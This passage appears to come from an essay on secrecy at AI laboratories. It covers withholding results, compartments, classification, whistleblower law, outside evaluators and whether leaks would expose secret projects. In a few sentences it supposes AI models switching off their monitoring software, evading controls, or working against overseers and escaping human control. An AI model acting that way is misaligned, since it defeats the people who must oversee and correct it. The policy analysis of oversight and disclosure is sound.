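Bostrom thought this drawback depended on timing. Methods published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so a laboratory could publish at first and stop later. But a laboratory that might stop publishing can't credibly promise to share its most powerful systems, and Musk favored openness because he wanted those systems shared. OpenAI has more or less published at first and stopped later. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training methods.

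### Withholding selected results

OpenAI tried selective secrecy in February 2019, when it published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but held back the full model. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. About six months later, in August, two recent master's graduates released their own copy, and OpenAI released the original in November. By then OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to tell whether withholding the model achieved much.

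This policy works only if outsiders can't easily recreate the withheld part from the published part. The GPT-2 paper described how the model worked, and the graduates mainly needed computing power to copy it. A leading model today would cost far more to recreate, so withholding its weights probably delays copying for longer than withholding GPT-2's did.

The table gives Bostrom's view of which things a laboratory should be open about.

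| Subject | Bostrom's view of openness |
|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Useful now, but it tightens the race as very advanced AI gets close |
| Safety techniques | Clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between competitors |

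Safety techniques are hard to separate from other AI techniques. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made language models far more useful and easier to sell.

### Keeping findings in small groups

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

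Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. A theory of alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation and makes results more trustworthy but does not make computers faster. Such a theory would be safe to publish. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern AI. Soares thought a cautious institute should delay publishing, perhaps for a very long time, until it knew which kind of theory it had.

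He also thought that secrecy helped researchers think. Those who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas that might speed up AI development, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings that everyone had agreed to keep private. These were their own impressions, and MIRI gave no measure of whether the meetings produced better research.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI, which would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders. If it released a finding late, other researchers would have less time to build on it and might waste effort rediscovering it. In late 2020 MIRI acknowledged that its private research had made too little progress, and its senior staff moved on to other approaches. This does not prove that secrecy was the problem, since most ambitious research fails, but few people outside MIRI had been able to point out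 what was going wrong.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It sorts projects into secret ones, which only people on a written list may know about, private ones, which only certain groups may know about, and public ones, which anyone may know about. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret. One coordinator, the chief executive, knows every secret. Staff should share secrets by talking and avoid writing them down where possible. Anyone who leaks a secret intentionally is dismissed, including senior managers.

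The policy also bars employees from revealing that Conjecture is using a published technique to train models faster, or is even interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture uses the lists because "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 4 percent. These figures imply far more leaking than estimates of deliberate disclosure do. At Grimes's rate, 30 people would have about a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret in ten years. But Conjecture designed the policy mainly to stop accidental leaks, and nobody has measured how often those happen among researchers.

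Small groups help if the figures are roughly right. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, and the 30 people work on five projects of six people each and know only about their own, any one secret has a 74 percent chance of surviving. The chance that all five secrets survive is still 21 percent, because all 30 people have to keep quiet.

### Classifying the research

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site. He thought no private company could protect its secrets from China. Classification therefore makes most sense if foreign intelligence services are the main threat and the research would stay valuable for years after the government had moved and vetted everyone.

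The President could not impose secrecy on privately funded AI research by order alone, because officials can't classify what a company discovers with its own money. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who produces it. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for AI.

A government project could use clearances, prison sentences and isolated buildings, but it would probably lose many foreign researchers and some Americans who would not accept the restrictions. Toner told senators that careful vetting of people with access to the most sensitive secrets was essential, but that broad measures against immigrants would damage American AI. She noted that state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring their staff intensively, so Congress could improve security by addressing those laws,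 without classifying anything.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

A secret that lasts only a few months may still be worth keeping. Suppose the leading laboratory owes its whole lead to one secret method and wants to pause for six months, as in Bostrom's example. Assume the chance of losing the secret is constant over time. The table shows the chance that no rival catches up during the pause.

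| Average life of the secret | Rival can use it at once | Rival needs three months to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 22% | 47% |
| 12 months | 61% | 78% |
| 5 years | 90% | 95% |

If rivals could use the method at once, keeping it secret for a year instead of four months would nearly triple the chance of completing the pause. Extending the secrecy to five years would add less.

Better security can't produce all of that gain, because rivals may discover the method themselves. If leaks alone or independent discovery alone would end the secret after a year on average, together they would end it after an average of six months. Even preventing every leak would raise the chance of completing the six-month pause only from 37 to 61 percent.

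The delay also does nothing for safety unless someone uses the time for safety work. A laboratory that spent its six months training a more powerful model would have a longer lead but the same untested controls. A delay is easier to justify when there is a specific task to finish. For example, a laboratory might let software makers use a new model to find and fix flaws in their products before it sells the model widely.

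### What compartments cost

RAND's higher security levels depend on compartments. Departing staff are much less of a problem if few people know each secret, but compartments slow research. Conjecture's policy acknowledges that asking many colleagues about a problem helps a great deal, and that most ideas are useful mainly for prompting other people's ideas.

If compartments slow a laboratory's research by a fifth, it loses 2.4 months of progress in a year. Its lead still grows if the compartments deny rivals methods that would have saved them four months, but shrinks if those methods would have saved them only one. A laboratory can't easily measure its own slowdown or the time its rivals would have saved, but it can limit the slowdown by restricting only its most valuable findings.

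Oppenheimer faced the same problem at Los Alamos. *Secrecy versus Openness*, the summary of a talk to the American Physical Society, describes how he introduced the laboratory's first formal secrecy rules in November 1943. He promised to make them as light a burden as possible and to reduce their interference with the work.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed in secret. The chip would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with a warrant listen in. Within about a year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, got hold of a device that used the same system and found that users could disable the police's access while keeping the encryption. The NSA's many skilled cryptographers had either missed this flaw or not thought it important.

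A laboratory checking its own safety controls could make the same kind of mistake. If each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others, 30 reviewers have a 45 percent chance of finding it and 300 are almost certain to. Colleagues who trained together and share assumptions are not independent, so adding more of them helps less. Bostrom argued that this matters more for safety than for performance. Developers soon find out if a model can't write a working program, but they can take much longer to find out that it is unsafe.

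### Protecting a method and concealing a risk

A laboratory can keep its methods secret without hiding its risks. An engine maker can keep its furnace schedule secret, but it has to tell aviation regulators if its blades crack after 9,000 hours of flight. Similarly, an AI company could keep its training recipe to itself and still report that a model had tried to switch off the software monitoring it during a test.

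Toner listed several kinds of information that companies should disclose:

- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities
- the goals and rules they train a model to follow
- their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient
- how far they use AI to automate their own research
- employees' warnings about risks to the public

She noted that these overlap little with companies' trade secrets. She also pointed out that the information is already on the companies' own computers, where spies may get it. The extra risk from giving a government office a copy therefore depends on how secure that office is compared with the company.

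The distinction is sometimes unclear, because a test result can itself be a useful hint. If a company reports that its new model can do a month of research without help, competitors learn that this is possible. A detailed account of how a model evaded its controls might also help someone make another model do the same. For such cases, Toner suggested choosing who receives the information. A company could publish a general finding, give the details to the government, and let an independent auditor check the evidence on the company's premises.

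### The case against building AGI in secret

Secrecy can also keep the public and most of the government from learning that a company has built AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued against this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months to announce their most advanced capabilities. He expected them to hide AGI for longer to avoid a public backlash and government restrictions, and meanwhile to use it to build more powerful systems.

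In that case, Kokotajlo argued, a few dozen people would judge whether the systems were safe, and company executives and a few officials would decide which warnings to act on. They would be in a hurry and have reasons to believe good news. If they wrongly concluded that a system was safe, they might give it access to everything while it was working against them. Even if they were right, they would control a technology powerful enough to help them take over the government.

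Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but their colleagues calculated that it would not. Kokotajlo expects similar disputes about AGI, with fewer calculations and more guesswork, because nobody has a theory that predicts what goals a trained system will have.

He proposed that companies publish their best internal test scores and their arguments that their systems are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models used internally, and let employees criticise the safety arguments in public without approval. He would still keep model weights away from terrorists. He accepted that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thought the extra scrutiny was worth it.

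Kokotajlo once thought, as Bostrom did, that openness would make the AI race more dangerous. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects China to find out through spying. General Groves hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress but not from Stalin, and Kokotajlo thinks the same would happen with a secret AGI project.

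The Soviet bomb programme is partly evidence against Kokotajlo's view. Stalin's spies had already reported on the American work, but Hiroshima and President Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement still made him try harder. Kokotajlo would presumably reply that AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they have less room to speed up than Stalin had in 1945. That seems right for the leading companies, but it is less clear for the Chinese government, which could still do a lot more.

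### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a secret project is dangerous, but American law protects them poorly. According to Toner, most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal activity, and building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

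California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, filled part of the gap. It protects employees of large developers when they tell the authorities that their employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But it covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have no protection. In April 2026 Toner urged Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect a wider range of employees across the country.

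Contracts can silence people too. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares for refusing. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

Classification would make whistleblowing harder. The executive order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, and staff can complain to an inspector general or to certain members of Congress. But someone who took the same complaint to an outside AI researcher would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act. Kokotajlo also expects companies to share the secret with the President early, so that he would see a whistleblower as a traitor. Few other officials would have the power to stop the project.

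A law could protect both the secret and the whistleblower by letting any employee of an AI project report a danger to a designated office with cleared technical staff, even if no one had broken the law. The employee could explain the danger without revealing the method to competitors.

### Letting outside evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators can find risks that its own staff have missed or played down, but each is also another person who might leak secrets.

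In the earlier example of departing staff, a method that 50 employees knew had about a 23 percent chance of leaking within a year. If ten evaluators also learned the method, and left and talked at the same rates, the chance would rise to about 26 percent. Suppose also that the company's staff have a 5 percent chance each year of missing a serious danger, and that the evaluators would catch a third of the dangers staff miss. In a given year, the evaluators would then have about a 1.7 percent chance of catching a danger that staff missed and about a 3.9 percent chance of causing an extra leak. Admitting them would be worthwhile if a missed danger was more than about 2.3 times as bad as a leak, which seems likely if the danger is a model that escapes human control.

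The company can improve on this by giving evaluators only what they need. Evaluators testing whether a model deceives its users need extensive access to the model, and perhaps to its training data and internal workings, but they rarely need to know how the company trained it so cheaply. They can also work on the company's computers, because copying files to their own offices would give hackers another place to steal them from.

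Evaluators who visit several companies pose a greater risk, because one person might learn the secrets of three competitors and become an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Using a separate team for each company would reduce that risk, but evaluators who had seen only one company would be worse at judging whether its precautions were unusually weak.

Confidentiality agreements protect an AI company's methods, but a badly written one could also stop outside evaluators from warning anyone. The agreement should let evaluators report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission. Otherwise the company would gain a reputation for openness while still controlling what outsiders learn.

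### Whether leaks would expose a secret project

If governments agreed to limit advanced AI, one of them might secretly break the agreement. People who think that secrets always get out may expect a leak to expose it. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong written after Snowden's disclosures, proposed that researchers pledge to resist unsafe projects, if necessary by exposing them. UFAI means unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with human interests. The post predicted that the fear of leaks would matter more than the leaks themselves, because managers who distrusted their staff would add rules and reject good candidates, which would slow the project down.

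Readers objected that a government would hire people who had not signed the pledge, so its project would have fewer staff who cared about safety. One reader added that a leak might only make the government speed up and hide the work better. Another guessed that there had been 10 to 20 ethically motivated leaks in two decades, among about five million people with clearances. Twenty leaks would be 0.2 per million people a year, far below Grimes's estimate.

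The table shows the chance that at least one person exposes a secret project within three years. It uses that reader's guess, Grimes's rate and the polygraph expert's maximum of 60 spies per million people a year. The calculation includes spies because another government could learn of the project from one and challenge the cheating, even if the public heard nothing.

| People who know about the project | At 0.2 per million a year | At 4.09 per million a year | At 60 per million a year |
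|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 2% | 31% | 99.5% |

Staff who thought a project might kill everyone would presumably be more willing to expose it than these rates suggest. But the managers of a forbidden project would choose staff for their loyalty.

The Soviet Union ran a much larger forbidden project. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built up a secret weapons programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed about 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. But the Soviet Union had violated the treaty for well over a decade before they got detailed inside information in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's laboratories, defected to Britain. One decisive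 disclosure in about 15 years among 30,000 people is roughly 2 per million people a year, about half of Grimes's rate. The rate among those who understood the project was higher, because many employees did not know its purpose.

An AI project might need far fewer people. Kokotajlo expects AGI to take over much of the research, which would leave fewer humans who could expose the project. A project of fifty people would be very unlikely to leak at any of the rates in the table. Large purchases of chips and the electricity to run them might be harder to hide.

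Governments could still make leaks more likely. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, later proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each country to give its citizens the right and duty to report violations. He called this societal verification. An AI agreement could include the same rule and offer asylum and money to people who came forward. These measures would probably work best in countries with independent courts and newspapers, and worst in countries that could most easily hide a project.
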